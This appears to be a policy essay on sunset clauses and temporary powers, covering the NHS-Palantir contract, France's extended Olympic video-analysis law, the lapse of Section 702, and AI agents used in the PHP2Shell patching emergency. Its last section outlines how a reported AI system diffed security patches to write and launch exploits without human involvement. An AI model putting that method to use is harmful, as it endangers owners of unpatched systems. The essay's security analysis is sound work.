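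The NHS had a legal right to leave its contract with Palantir in 2027, but ministers found they could not use it because nobody had shown that hospitals could carry on without the platform. An exit right gives a customer little power without a tested replacement, and the supplier knows this too. The same will apply to AI agents once staff depend on them.

### The timetable for 2029

The new plan could easily produce the same problem. Frith expects the procurement to take 18 months. Even if it begins in July 2027, only about three months will remain between choosing a supplier and the end of Palantir's contract in March 2029. If it begins after September, the contract will end before a supplier is chosen. The government may intend the 18 months to include the move, but that would be fast by Thompson's estimate. Otherwise, the government will have to rely on the support period that Foxglove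 described or use one of the two remaining one-year extensions.

The NHS will probably also have more to move by then. In a planning document from October 2025, NHS England said it expected all hospital, community and mental health trusts to be using the platform by 2028/29, the financial year in which the contract ends. Bhayat said this was not compulsory and trusts with better tools could keep them, and Gill agreed to look at the plan again. If the expansion goes ahead anyway, many trusts will be training staff on Palantir's software just as the NHS prepares to replace it.

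The Doctors' Association UK and its allies want an exit plan now, before the government chooses a new supplier, and they want trusts to stop using the platform or expanding its use. Stopping now could harm patients in the hospitals that depend on it most, but there is little reason to delay the exit plan. The NHS could start by moving one service in a few hospitals to another system and recording how long the move takes and what goes wrong. This would give ministers some evidence of their own about disruption before they next have to decide.

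## France's Olympic video surveillance

The 2024 Paris Olympics were an exceptional event rather than a declared emergency, but the French law that authorised AI software to analyse security camera images around them set an end date for its use. French politicians had the results of an independent evaluation, which British ministers lacked when they extended Palantir's contract. The evaluators called the software's usefulness "limited but real". Its authorisation was due to end in March 2025, but Parliament has since extended it to the end of 2030 and allowed the software in many more places.

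### From a camera to an alert

The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch the images, according to the official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The software picks out the few images that may need attention.

Staff first set up the software for each camera, for example by marking out an area that nobody should enter. It analyses the live images and sends an alert when it detects an event from a fixed list, such as an abandoned bag. An operator looks at the images and decides whether to send somebody. The software takes no action itself, so it is not an AI agent.

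Transport operators and local authorities were already using such software before 2023, although it was unclear whether this was legal. In 2022 the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, warned that software for detecting suspicious behaviour brought a change "of degree and of nature" in the surveillance of public streets. The warning appears in *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), a report by the law committee of the Sénat, the upper house. Because the regulator warned of this change in advance and Parliament debated it, the original experiment was not function creep in Koops's strict sense.

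### What the 2023 law allowed and banned

Article 10 of the Olympics law of May 2023 allowed the software at sporting, recreational and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The law covered concerts and festivals as well as the Games, along with the streets around a venue and the public transport serving it. Only the police, the gendarmerie, the fire services and the security staff of SNCF and the Paris transport operator, RATP, could act on the alerts.

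The law banned:

- facial recognition, other biometric identification and any use of biometric data
- automated links with other systems that process personal data
- prosecutions or decisions about individuals based on an alert alone

Each use needed approval from a prefect, the state's local representative, who could grant it for at most one month at a time and renew it. The law said that the prefect "may" end an approval when the reasons for it no longer applied. Before the law took effect, France's constitutional court ruled in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) that the prefect must end the approval immediately in such cases.

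The MPs who challenged the law argued that an end date of 31 March 2025 was too late, because the Games would be over by September 2024. They also thought the software could not detect some of the events without biometric data. The Conseil rejected both arguments, replying that the experiment was never only for the Games and that Parliament had set a precise limit on its length. It left it to the government to choose events that software could detect without biometrics.

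The Conseil also noted that the law did not allow the software to be used where the only risk was to property. It added that when Parliament decided whether to make the system permanent, it would have to draw on the evaluation and consider how well the system had prevented threats to public order.

### What the evaluators found

The evaluation committee had an independent chair, Christian Vigouroux, and included members of Parliament. It delivered its report in January 2025, two months before the end date.

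The Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes had used the software 47 times, at about 30 events and in about 70 places, with around 800 cameras. The experiment cost about €0.9 million. The software ran for 29 days during the Games, but other events rarely lasted more than two or three days. The interior ministry had ruled out drones and software that keeps learning from the images it analyses. Cannes used a product from the company Videtics and the other three used one from Wintics, so the committee mostly evaluated the Wintics product.

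The results varied a great deal between the eight types of event that the government had approved:

| Type of event | How well the software detected it |
|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | Satisfactory overall |
| Person or vehicle going the wrong way | Satisfactory overall |
| Too many people in one place | Satisfactory overall |
| Crowd movement | Uncertain, with very few alerts |
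| Abandoned object | Uneven |
| Weapon (tested only in Cannes) | Uneven |
| Fire | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory |

The software recognised overcrowding fairly well, but the committee thought this was of limited practical value. Across the experiment, alerts led to eight interventions on the ground, seven by SNCF and one by the Paris police, mainly for intrusions. The experiment cost more than €100,000 per intervention. The senators argued that interventions are not the only measure of success, since an alert can help an operator who checks it and finds nothing wrong.

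These figures probably understate what the software could do, because an exceptional number of police were on duty during the Games and an officer standing nearby has little need of an alert. But the evaluation may also overstate the software's performance in one respect. The committee had trouble measuring the events the software missed, since counting them would have meant searching footage that had produced no alert. The "satisfactory" ratings are therefore better evidence about the alerts the software sent than about the events it missed.

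The evidence on safeguards is more favourable. The committee concluded that the system, as it stood, did not harm civil liberties in its design or its use. The CNIL carried out nine inspections and told the senators that users had generally kept to the permitted uses, although its files were still open. The Paris police broke one rule by publishing an authorisation five days after they started using the software. The committee also found the authorities' public information "too discreet" for people to understand the system properly, and received very little feedback from them.

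The committee did not recommend ending, extending or keeping the system. It regarded this as a political choice outside its remit.

### The senators' case for extra time

The Sénat's law committee published its assessment on 19 February 2025, with a subtitle that translates as "after the Games, let's play extra time". It found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, so it recommended an extension. All four users had also asked to keep the software or at least continue testing it.

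The senators wanted to try the software for longer periods and away from major events, in clearly defined places with serious security risks, for example to detect intruders in the most sensitive parts of the transport network. They did not want this longer-term use inside trains and buses. They also asked for better training, much more public information, and interim reports from an evaluation committee whose independence the law would guarantee.

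The senators' diagnosis of the trial seems right, but it does not by itself justify an extension. An end date is meant to make supporters of an experiment argue for continuing it. If inconclusive results are enough to extend it, they benefit as much from a poor trial as from a successful one. The senators' proposal was better than a bare extension because it included ways to make the next trial more informative, so it matters which parts Parliament adopted.

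### Three attempts to move the end date

Parliament first tried to extend the experiment through a transport security law. The Conseil struck down the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had no direct or indirect link to the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a submission on another law. The ruling concerned parliamentary procedure, not whether the software worked. By then the end date had passed, so the legal authority lapsed for almost a year. French legislators had voted for renewal but made a procedural mistake, whereas Section 702 in the United States expired because legislators did not renew it.

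The software remained in place after the lapse. The Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), a record of debate in the lower house, includes an MP's complaint that some towns had illegally acquired video analysis tools.

That debate was about the second attempt, in a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics. The rapporteur, the MP who examined the bill for the Assemblée nationale, said the organisers of the 2024 Games had run short of time, particularly with video analysis. The threat to the Games was real. According to another report for the Assemblée nationale, saboteurs attacked several high-speed railway lines on the night before the 2024 opening ceremony.

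The Winter Games bill became law on 20 March 2026 and revived the experiment until 2027. The 2027 end date was odd for a law about an event in 2030, as the rapporteur had noticed. Early testing could still have helped the organisers prepare, but the software's authorisation would expire at least two years before the Games began.

The third attempt came four months later in RIPOST, a broad public order law whose name stands for "immediate responses to phenomena disturbing public order, security and tranquillity". Its measures against unlicensed raves and dangerous driving drew most of the attention. The Conseil upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026 and struck down several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026). Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026) reported on 1 September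 that the law had appeared in the official journal with its main measures intact. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists the extension, in Article 50, among the measures that became law after the Conseil's decision (number 2026-915 DC).

### What RIPOST changed

Article 50 did much more than move the date. The final text that the Assemblée nationale adopted in July 2026 compares with the original law as follows:

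| | 2023 law | RIPOST |
|---|---|---|
| End date | 31 March 2025 | 31 December 2030 |
| Places | High-risk events, their surroundings and the transport serving them | The same, plus high-risk buildings and public places on a list drawn up by the interior minister |
| Purpose | Protecting particular events from terrorism and serious threats to people's safety | Preventing terrorism and serious threats to people's safety in any of these places |
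| Length of each approval | One month, renewable | For events, one month, renewable; for places at risk because of exceptional circumstances, up to three months, renewable; for places at permanent risk, as long as the permit for the cameras |

The approvals for places at permanent risk are the biggest change. Under the 2023 law, the software had to stop when the event ended. It can now run every day at a listed building for as long as the building's cameras have a permit, up to the end of 2030. La Quadrature du Net objects to three-month approvals that prefects can renew indefinitely, but the rule for places at permanent risk is even looser.

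The extension in RIPOST widened the software's purpose as well as adding places where it could be used. The risks are the same as in 2023, but the original law let the authorities use the software against them only to protect an event, and RIPOST removed that condition. Supporters said that the purposes had not changed, and an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to put the extension back into the bill described it as "strictly" maintaining them.

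Article 50 left the ban on facial recognition in place. It also requires an approval to be suspended when the conditions for it no longer hold. This resembles the Conseil's 2023 ruling but is weaker, because the approval is suspended rather than ended.

The minister's list, which was still unknown in September 2026, will largely determine how far the software spreads. La Quadrature du Net fears that the software could affect every town in France, because officials have interpreted the risk of terrorism broadly. They have approved it for Taylor Swift concerts, a music awards ceremony and football matches. Including concerts is understandable in a city where terrorists attacked one in 2015, but the examples suggest that "particularly exposed" is a fairly easy test to meet.

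### Did the renewals depend on results?

Supporters argued that the first trial was too short and that the safeguards had worked. The evaluation supports the first point quite well. The committee found that the software's usefulness depended on how long it ran and how long each camera had been in training, and that the software was less useful where policing was heavy. A longer trial in ordinary conditions would address these problems, but it would have to extend beyond major events.

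The point about safeguards is a weaker argument for RIPOST. The committee approved of a system that ran at particular events under one-month approvals. It expected that officials might later want to use the software outside exceptional settings, and named this as one of the difficulties of its task. Its finding on civil liberties does not automatically apply to software that runs at a public building every day for years.

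Opponents exaggerated too. Vicot, Saulignac and other Socialist MPs, who tried to delete the extension from RIPOST, wrote that the evaluations had revealed "fairly flagrant" ineffectiveness. That reasonably describes the software's detection of fires and falls, but not its detection of intrusions. In the December 2025 debate, an MP claimed that the authorities had no real control over the algorithms because private companies created them. But the interior ministry supervised the software's design, and one of its officials had to be present while users set it up. The users complained that this supervision was too strict.

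But opponents were largely right that renewal did not depend on results. The software's legal authority lapsed from the end of March 2025 until March 2026, and Parliament adopted RIPOST four months after restoring it, so there was hardly any time to gather new evidence between the evaluation and the decision to expand the system. Article 50 also sets no standard that the software must meet by 2030, and it keeps the types of event that the software detected badly.

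Parliament also followed only some of the senators' advice. Article 50 allows longer use away from major events, as they had suggested, but contains none of their proposals on training, public information or the independence of the evaluators. The government could still introduce some of these by decree. In September 2026 La Quadrature du Net was asking whether the evaluation committee would continue.

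The Conseil's 2023 condition did not prevent this, because it applied to a decision to make the system permanent, which Parliament has never taken. Parliament has kept calling the system an experiment, and repeated temporary extensions can keep it running for years without anyone having to show that it works. La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of "small steps". There may have been no such plan in 2023, since the later extensions came in separate laws with different justifications, but the result is much the same.

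Some legislators already want to go further. A bill introduced in the Sénat in May 2026 would make video analysis generally available for events such as broken glass, stray animals, fires and people on the ground. In the official trial, the software performed worst on the last two. A separate bill in the Assemblée nationale would extend the Olympic model to shops to prevent theft, although the 2023 law had excluded risks to property alone. An MP tried to add the same measure to RIPOST, but the joint committee of the two houses removed it.

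Parliament could have kept the software in use while tying the extension to the evidence. It could have renewed the experiment only for detecting intrusions, wrong-way movement and overcrowding. It could have required users to check a sample of footage that had produced no alerts, so that the next evaluators could estimate how much the software missed. It could also have decided in advance that a second inconclusive result would end the experiment.

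## Section 702: a US surveillance law that expired

The US Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but intelligence agencies can keep using it until March 2027. The law lets them collect foreigners' calls, emails and other messages from American companies without a separate court order for each person. It grew out of surveillance that began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. American politicians could not agree on a new end date for the law, unlike French politicians, who kept moving the end date of their video experiment.

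### From a secret program to a temporary law

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a special court, the FISA court, to approve spying inside the United States. The government generally has to show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. After the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without going to the court. The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005.

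Congress then gave this kind of surveillance a legal basis. It first passed a temporary law, the Protect America Act, which lasted from August 2007 until February 2008. In July 2008, it passed the statute that contains Section 702. That statute also had an end date, which Congress extended in 2012 and 2018, by at least five years each time.

In 2024 Congress renewed the law for only two years. An amendment to require a warrant for searches of Americans' data failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie (Connecticut Public, 2026), but Congress tightened the FBI's internal rules. Marquis (2025), in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, thought these reforms might help a renewal without further changes pass in 2026. Instead, Congress passed two short extensions that spring and then let the law lapse.

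The surveillance grew over time. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) describes the latest increase as consistent with those of earlier years. In April 2025 the FISA court approved a new category of collection, on drug trafficking, which it had refused two months earlier. Section 702 covered foreign intelligence in general from the start, so much of this growth is expansion rather than function creep. The searches for Americans' messages come closer to function creep, because the law prohibits the agencies from targeting Americans.

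### How the FBI gets to read Americans' messages

The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, write a certification that sets out how the agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they collect. The FISA court can then approve surveillance for up to a year. The government sends directives to phone, email and cloud companies, which must hand over the targets' communications. No judge approves the individual targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

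The targets must be foreigners whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad, but the people they write to can be anywhere. If a target in Berlin emails a business partner in Chicago, the agencies can collect the email without targeting the partner. The agencies call this incidental collection.

An FBI agent who later becomes interested in the partner can search the stored messages for the partner's name or email address and read the results without a warrant. To get the same messages from the partner's email company in a criminal investigation, the agent would generally have to show a judge probable cause.

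The FBI made 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2025 figure was about a third higher than the 5,518 searches made in 2024, though ODNI called the increase slight.

### The lapse, step by step

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 March 2026 | The FISA court approved another year of surveillance |
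| April 2026 | Congress extended the law for a few days, then until 12 June |
| 5 June 2026 | The Senate voted against advancing a long-term renewal |
| 11 June 2026 | Three-week extensions failed in both chambers |
| 12 June 2026 | The law expired |
| 17 March 2027 | The court's approval runs out |

In late spring, legislators seemed to be moving towards a three-year extension with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no experience in national security, as acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that even the Democrats closest to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law as long as Pulte was Trump's choice. They feared he would use the intelligence against the president's opponents, as he had done with his housing post.

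On 11 June, Republican leaders tried to extend Section 702 for three more weeks. Democrats and a minority of Republicans blocked the extension, according to The Washington Times (2026), and members of both chambers left Washington. The next day, an automatic repeal took effect for all of Title VII, the part of FISA that contains Section 702.

The surveillance continued because of a transition rule in the 2008 statute. Under that rule, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, any order, authorization or directive already issued "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration". The court had approved the latest certification less than three months before the lapse, so most of its one-year term remained. The agencies kept their existing targets and could add new ones.

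Congress had still not renewed the law by early December 2026. If it does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target from 17 March 2027, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government could hardly get orders for some 350,000 people, many of whom would not meet the test, so the surveillance would shrink enormously after that date.

### Why laws contain savings provisions

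Lawyers call this kind of rule a savings provision. It keeps certain orders, rights or proceedings in effect after the law behind them has ended. One purpose is to prevent an operation from stopping halfway because legislators missed a deadline. Another is to protect outsiders who have to cooperate, since a company that hands over customers' messages without legal authority can face lawsuits.

The Protect America Act also had a savings provision when it lapsed in February 2008. Michael Mukasey, the attorney general at the time, and Jamil Jaffer recall in Roll Call's *Turning down the lights on US surveillance authorities* (2026) that companies still reduced their cooperation and balked at new requests. Yahoo fought a directive in court, but the FISA court ruled that directives issued before the lapse remained valid, and Yahoo had to comply.

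Congress later strengthened the rule, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*. The rule now expressly keeps companies' protection from lawsuits in force, and a company that refuses a valid directive risks a fine of at least $250,000 a day.

Before the 2026 lapse, phone carriers were again reluctant to take part without explicit assurances from the government, according to unnamed sources cited by KTVZ. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that the lapse was not a "horrific risk" but that Congress was irresponsible to accept any risk it could easily avoid. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, replied that the FISA court has 30 days to settle such a challenge and had already dealt with the main legal question. Goitein's legal argument is stronger, but Gerstell's point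 is about a delay of days or weeks, which the court cannot rule out.

The savings provision also preserves the safeguards for now. Title VII still applies to the surveillance that continues, and the FISA court still oversees it. Mukasey and Jaffer's warning that "virtually every" protection for Americans' privacy disappears with the statute is therefore premature, though it is sound for the period after March 2027. Title VII also required a court order to target Americans abroad, and they expect the government to return to the older system, which required only the attorney general's approval.

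Six days before the lapse, the senior Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to find other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. When a power and its safeguards expire together, an agency may therefore turn to a power with weaker safeguards. Australia had a smaller version of this problem when the criminal penalties for misusing COVIDSafe data lapsed while some states still held copies.

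A savings provision delays the actual end of surveillance under an expired law. Under Section 702 the delay can be almost a year, and the government can partly control it by seeking a new certification shortly before the law expires. Legislators could limit the delay by setting a final date for all surveillance under the law, regardless of the date on the last court order.

### Who has to act, and who gains from the deadline

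Opponents of an ordinary law need majorities in both chambers, and usually the president's signature, to repeal it. A sunset clause shifts this burden to the law's supporters. Section 702's clause worked in this basic sense in June 2026, when the law's supporters had to assemble a majority and its opponents could win by withholding their votes.

The deadline also gave leverage to people who wanted something other than repeal. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a long-standing supporter of Section 702, made his vote depend on Pulte, telling Connecticut Public that Trump would have to drop him to get a quick renewal. Trump named a permanent director, the prosecutor Jay Clayton, on the day the extensions failed, though he said Pulte would still serve "for a short while". The timing suggests the pressure had some effect.

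Mukasey and Jaffer call the sunset clause a "hostage ransom mechanism" and consider it indefensible to use wartime intelligence as leverage in a dispute over personnel. But the post in dispute, director of national intelligence, is connected to the law, which weakens their criticism. The director signs the certifications and oversees the agencies that use the data, so it was reasonable for legislators to ask who would hold that power before renewing the law.

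Supporters of the law can also use a deadline. EPIC, a US privacy group, reports in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) that the supporters' leaders refused to allow votes on major reforms. The Brennan Center adds that supporters warned that surveillance would "go dark" on 12 June. This left members with a choice between the existing law and an apparent emergency. The savings provision made the warning much less credible, which probably made it easier to vote no.

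Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which changed the bargaining again. The new Congress will meet in January, more than two months before the court's approval runs out. Himes, who is in line to chair the intelligence committee, now wants to renew the law before the new Congress meets. He expects that otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702 that gets reauthorized", according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has sought reform for years, opposes renewing the law without major changes and thinks he has never been so close to getting them.

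Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. This would largely undo the effect of the sunset clause by returning the burden to opponents of Section 702, who would have to vote against the whole defence bill to oppose the renewal. More than 25 civil society groups objected to the plan in a joint letter on 12 November. By 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include the renewal.

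### Continuity or a warrant

The government bases its case for continuity on how much it uses the data, estimating that information collected under Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. Supporters credit the law with helping to stop an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in Austria in 2024, locate the head of al-Qaeda and free American hostages, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*. In November the attorney general and the directors of national intelligence and the CIA told Congress that further delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad.

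The 60% figure comes from the government, and some of the contributions it counts may be small. Even so, a program of this size probably produces much of value. Most reformers don't dispute that. They would keep the collection of foreigners' messages but require a court order before anyone searches them for an American. The successes that supporters list are mainly evidence for the collection, not for searching it without a court order.

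Reformers cite many abuses. EPIC's *702 Bipartisan Coalition Letter* (2026) mentions improper searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and for members of Congress, journalists and protesters on the left and right. The FBI also repeatedly broke its own standards in searches about the racial justice protests of 2020 and the Capitol riot of January 2021, according to PBS's *Trump urges extending FISA program as some lawmakers push for privacy protections*.

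Supporters reply that the 2024 reforms fixed this. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the FBI followed the latest search rules 98.5% of the time, and it inferred that the reforms were deterring unnecessary searches. But it worried that agents had become reluctant to make proper searches, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. EPIC and its allies disagree and accuse the FBI of systematically evading the 2024 rules. If they are right, the official count of searches may be too low.

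The fall in searches helps both sides a little. It suggests that internal rules can change the FBI's behaviour without a warrant requirement. It also weakens the objection that judges could not handle the workload, since they would have to consider thousands of searches a year instead of more than a hundred thousand. Neither side can easily show what the FBI missed by searching less.

AI adds to the reformers' case because it can make the same stored messages more revealing. An agent who searches for somebody's name has traditionally had to read the results. A language model could summarise years of that person's messages in minutes and infer things that no single message states, such as an illness or an affair. This would not require more collection or more searches, so the official statistics might not show the change at all. Software might also protect privacy by filtering out irrelevant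 messages before an agent sees them. These possibilities are a reason for rules on what agencies may do with search results as well as on who may search.

A warrant requirement would still leave most people in the database unprotected, because it would apply only to searches for Americans. The agencies could continue to search for a German or Japanese user of an American email service without a warrant.

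### What happened to earlier temporary powers

Legislatures have often renewed counter-terrorism laws that had end dates, or made their powers permanent. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act passed about a week after the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974 and was due to last six months. Parliament renewed or re-enacted it for about 25 years, then replaced it with a permanent law, the Terrorism Act 2000.

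The expiry dates in the Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the 2001 attacks, had more varied results. Sixteen of the act's surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a few short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and gave the other two new end dates.

One of those two, Section 215, shows how a sunset clause can lead to reform. It let the government demand business records, and the NSA used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress extended it several times while most of the public didn't know about the bulk collection. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the program in 2013, and when Section 215 next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress banned bulk collection. The end date had achieved little in earlier renewals. It mattered in 2015 because legislators and voters had new information, so supporters of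 the power had to accept changes to keep it.

Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal. Its savings provision let the FBI keep using the power, with no end date, in investigations that had begun before the lapse. The transition rule for Section 702 is stricter, because all remaining authority ends when the last court order expires.

These laws are prominent, so they cannot show how often sunset clauses lead to repeal, but they suggest that an end date works better when fresh evidence arrives shortly before it. In 2026 such evidence exists but is secret. Wyden told the Senate that when the FISA court approved the current certification in March, it found "major compliance problems" related to Americans' constitutional rights (Congressional Record, 2026). He added that, according to press reports, the administration was appealing the ruling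 to avoid fixing them.

Members of Congress have received the classified opinion. In April the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to publish it within 15 days, to inform the debate on renewal. It was still secret on 24 November, when EPIC sued for its release. If Congress renews the law before the opinion comes out, voters will not know which problems their representatives chose to accept.

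## AI agents in software security emergencies

Congress wrote an end date into Section 702, but an organisation can give an AI agent emergency access to its computers without setting one. Security flaws often give organisations a reason to grant this access. When researchers find a serious flaw in widely used software, everyone who runs it has to install a fix, called a patch, before attackers use the flaw, and AI is shortening the time they have.

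### Three days to fix a flaw

On 10 June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, ordered federal civilian agencies to fix their most dangerous flaws within three days. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive, gives AI as one of the reasons, because attackers who use it may need less time to exploit a flaw after the patch comes out. Four questions determine the deadline:

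- Is the affected system exposed to the public internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers have already used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

An agency has three calendar days to patch for the riskiest combinations of answers. For others, it has 14 or 60 days, or can wait for the next major upgrade, according to Action1's *CISA BOD 26-04*. In some of the three-day cases, the agency must also do "forensic triage", which means checking whether somebody broke in before the patch was installed.

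Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, set the same date for cloud companies. It will revoke the certification of any company that still does not follow its rules after 7 March 2027.

A three-day deadline is a big change from current practice. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days, according to figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that CISA had rejected a 24-hour deadline in favour of one that agencies could meet, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems*. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of cases fell into the three-day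 group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Even if only 1% of cases get a three-day deadline, a very large number of cases could still produce one most weeks.

The directive does not bind hospitals or private companies, but it may still affect them. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule everyone should follow. *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* (Rosanes, 2026) says insurers may also use the timelines as a benchmark.

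An organisation can meet a three-day deadline without an AI agent by bringing in more staff or taking the affected system off the internet until a patch is ready. Both are expensive, and a hospital cannot take its patient records offline for long. The other way to save time is to shorten the checks. IT departments normally test a patch on a copy of the system, ask a manager or committee to approve it, and install it at a quiet hour. If an agent can do the technical work in an afternoon, human approval becomes the slowest step, and managers have a reason to drop it.

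Techstrong Learning's *Should You Allow Fully Autonomous AI Remediation?*, a page advertising a sponsored webinar, describes a new sales pitch for AI that finds a flaw and also installs the fix on live systems. It warns that this breaks with decades of change-management practice. Action1, a software vendor, argues that even 72 hours may be too long to wait for a patch.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

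Organisations had even less time to respond to the flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. According to *php2shell*, a web developer's account (Deniz, 2026), a post about two critical flaws leaked on 20 October 2026, before the official announcement, and PHP's developers released an emergency fix the next day. In one flaw, a request that used up PHP's memory allowance at the wrong moment could leave half-prepared data that PHP later used. In the other, an error could leave PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

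Government agencies and media organisations were among those that took their websites offline on 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that these shutdowns were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites.

The number of successful attacks is less clear. Amazon's security team traced one attempt to 17 October, four days before the fix, according to a post quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported mass activity soon after the fix, but the headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* suggests that large-scale attacks had not followed. The two reports are compatible if most of the early activity was scans and failed attempts. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China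 had used the flaws in a breach of a network linked to the US government, and that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls. By then, CISA had given federal agencies until 29 October to deal with the flaws, according to *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether "Black October" was a real emergency or an overreaction. The flaws were dangerous. Deniz mentions a researcher who took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server that held $2,000 in Bitcoin as bait. It is less clear whether so many sites needed to go offline, but a manager who had to decide on 21 October how much access to give an agent could not wait to find out. Governments were in much the same position when they launched contact-tracing apps without evidence that the apps worked.

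AI was used for both defence and attack. OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). In November Google reported that an AI system had turned security patches into attacks with no human involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The system watched popular web applications for updates and compared the code before and after each one to find out what the patch had repaired. It then wrote and launched an attack on the flaw (Faisal, 2026, *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*). A patch can therefore show attackers how to target anyone who has not installed it.

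### What agents have done, and what people expect of them

Deniz describes first-hand how AI agents were used in the PHP emergency. A client had more than 300 websites, some of which nobody had touched for years, and no reliable list of what ran where. Five people each took a batch of sites and worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. About 100 sites were already fine. Another 100 or so needed a newer operating system or a different server, and the rest had code too old for the fixed versions of PHP. The agent read error logs and adapted the old code. The team reviewed and tested every site before switching it over, and had them all ready for the upgrade within 24 hours.

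This is modest evidence, because it comes from one team's work for one client and Deniz also develops a tool for managing websites. But it weakens the claim that emergencies leave no time for human approval, since five people each checked about 60 sites in a day.

The agent also found security problems in the old code that were unrelated to the PHP flaws. That was useful, and it is a small example of how an agent's work can spread beyond the task that justified it.

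Eight days after the fix, Deniz proposed a small program that would run continuously on each server, connected to the owner's AI agent, to detect attacks and quickly apply protective measures. Deniz reasoned that AI had helped a lot in the crisis. The proposal shows how quickly a good result in an emergency can become an argument for permanent access, although it is for a new product and would not keep an emergency agent in place.

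The commercial products differ in how much they leave to people. In August 2026, the software company Harness launched agents that find flaws, identify the ones attackers could use, and write and test fixes, according to SC Media's *Harness launches AI agents to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026). A developer must still approve each fix. GitHub has a similar tool for working through backlogs of security problems. In *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, Zorz (2026) discusses who is responsible when such a tool produces a bad patch.

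There are good reasons to keep a person in charge of approving patches. The password company 1Password found that AI-written patches failed to fix the flaw fully in more than half of the cases it tested (Underhill, 2026, *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*). TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* adds that the tests covered six known flaws and that some patches changed how the software behaved or introduced new flaws. Six flaws is a small sample, and newer models may do better. The result also applies only to agents that write patches. Installing a patch from the software's own developers is an easier job, though an agent doing so can still break a system that depended on the old version.

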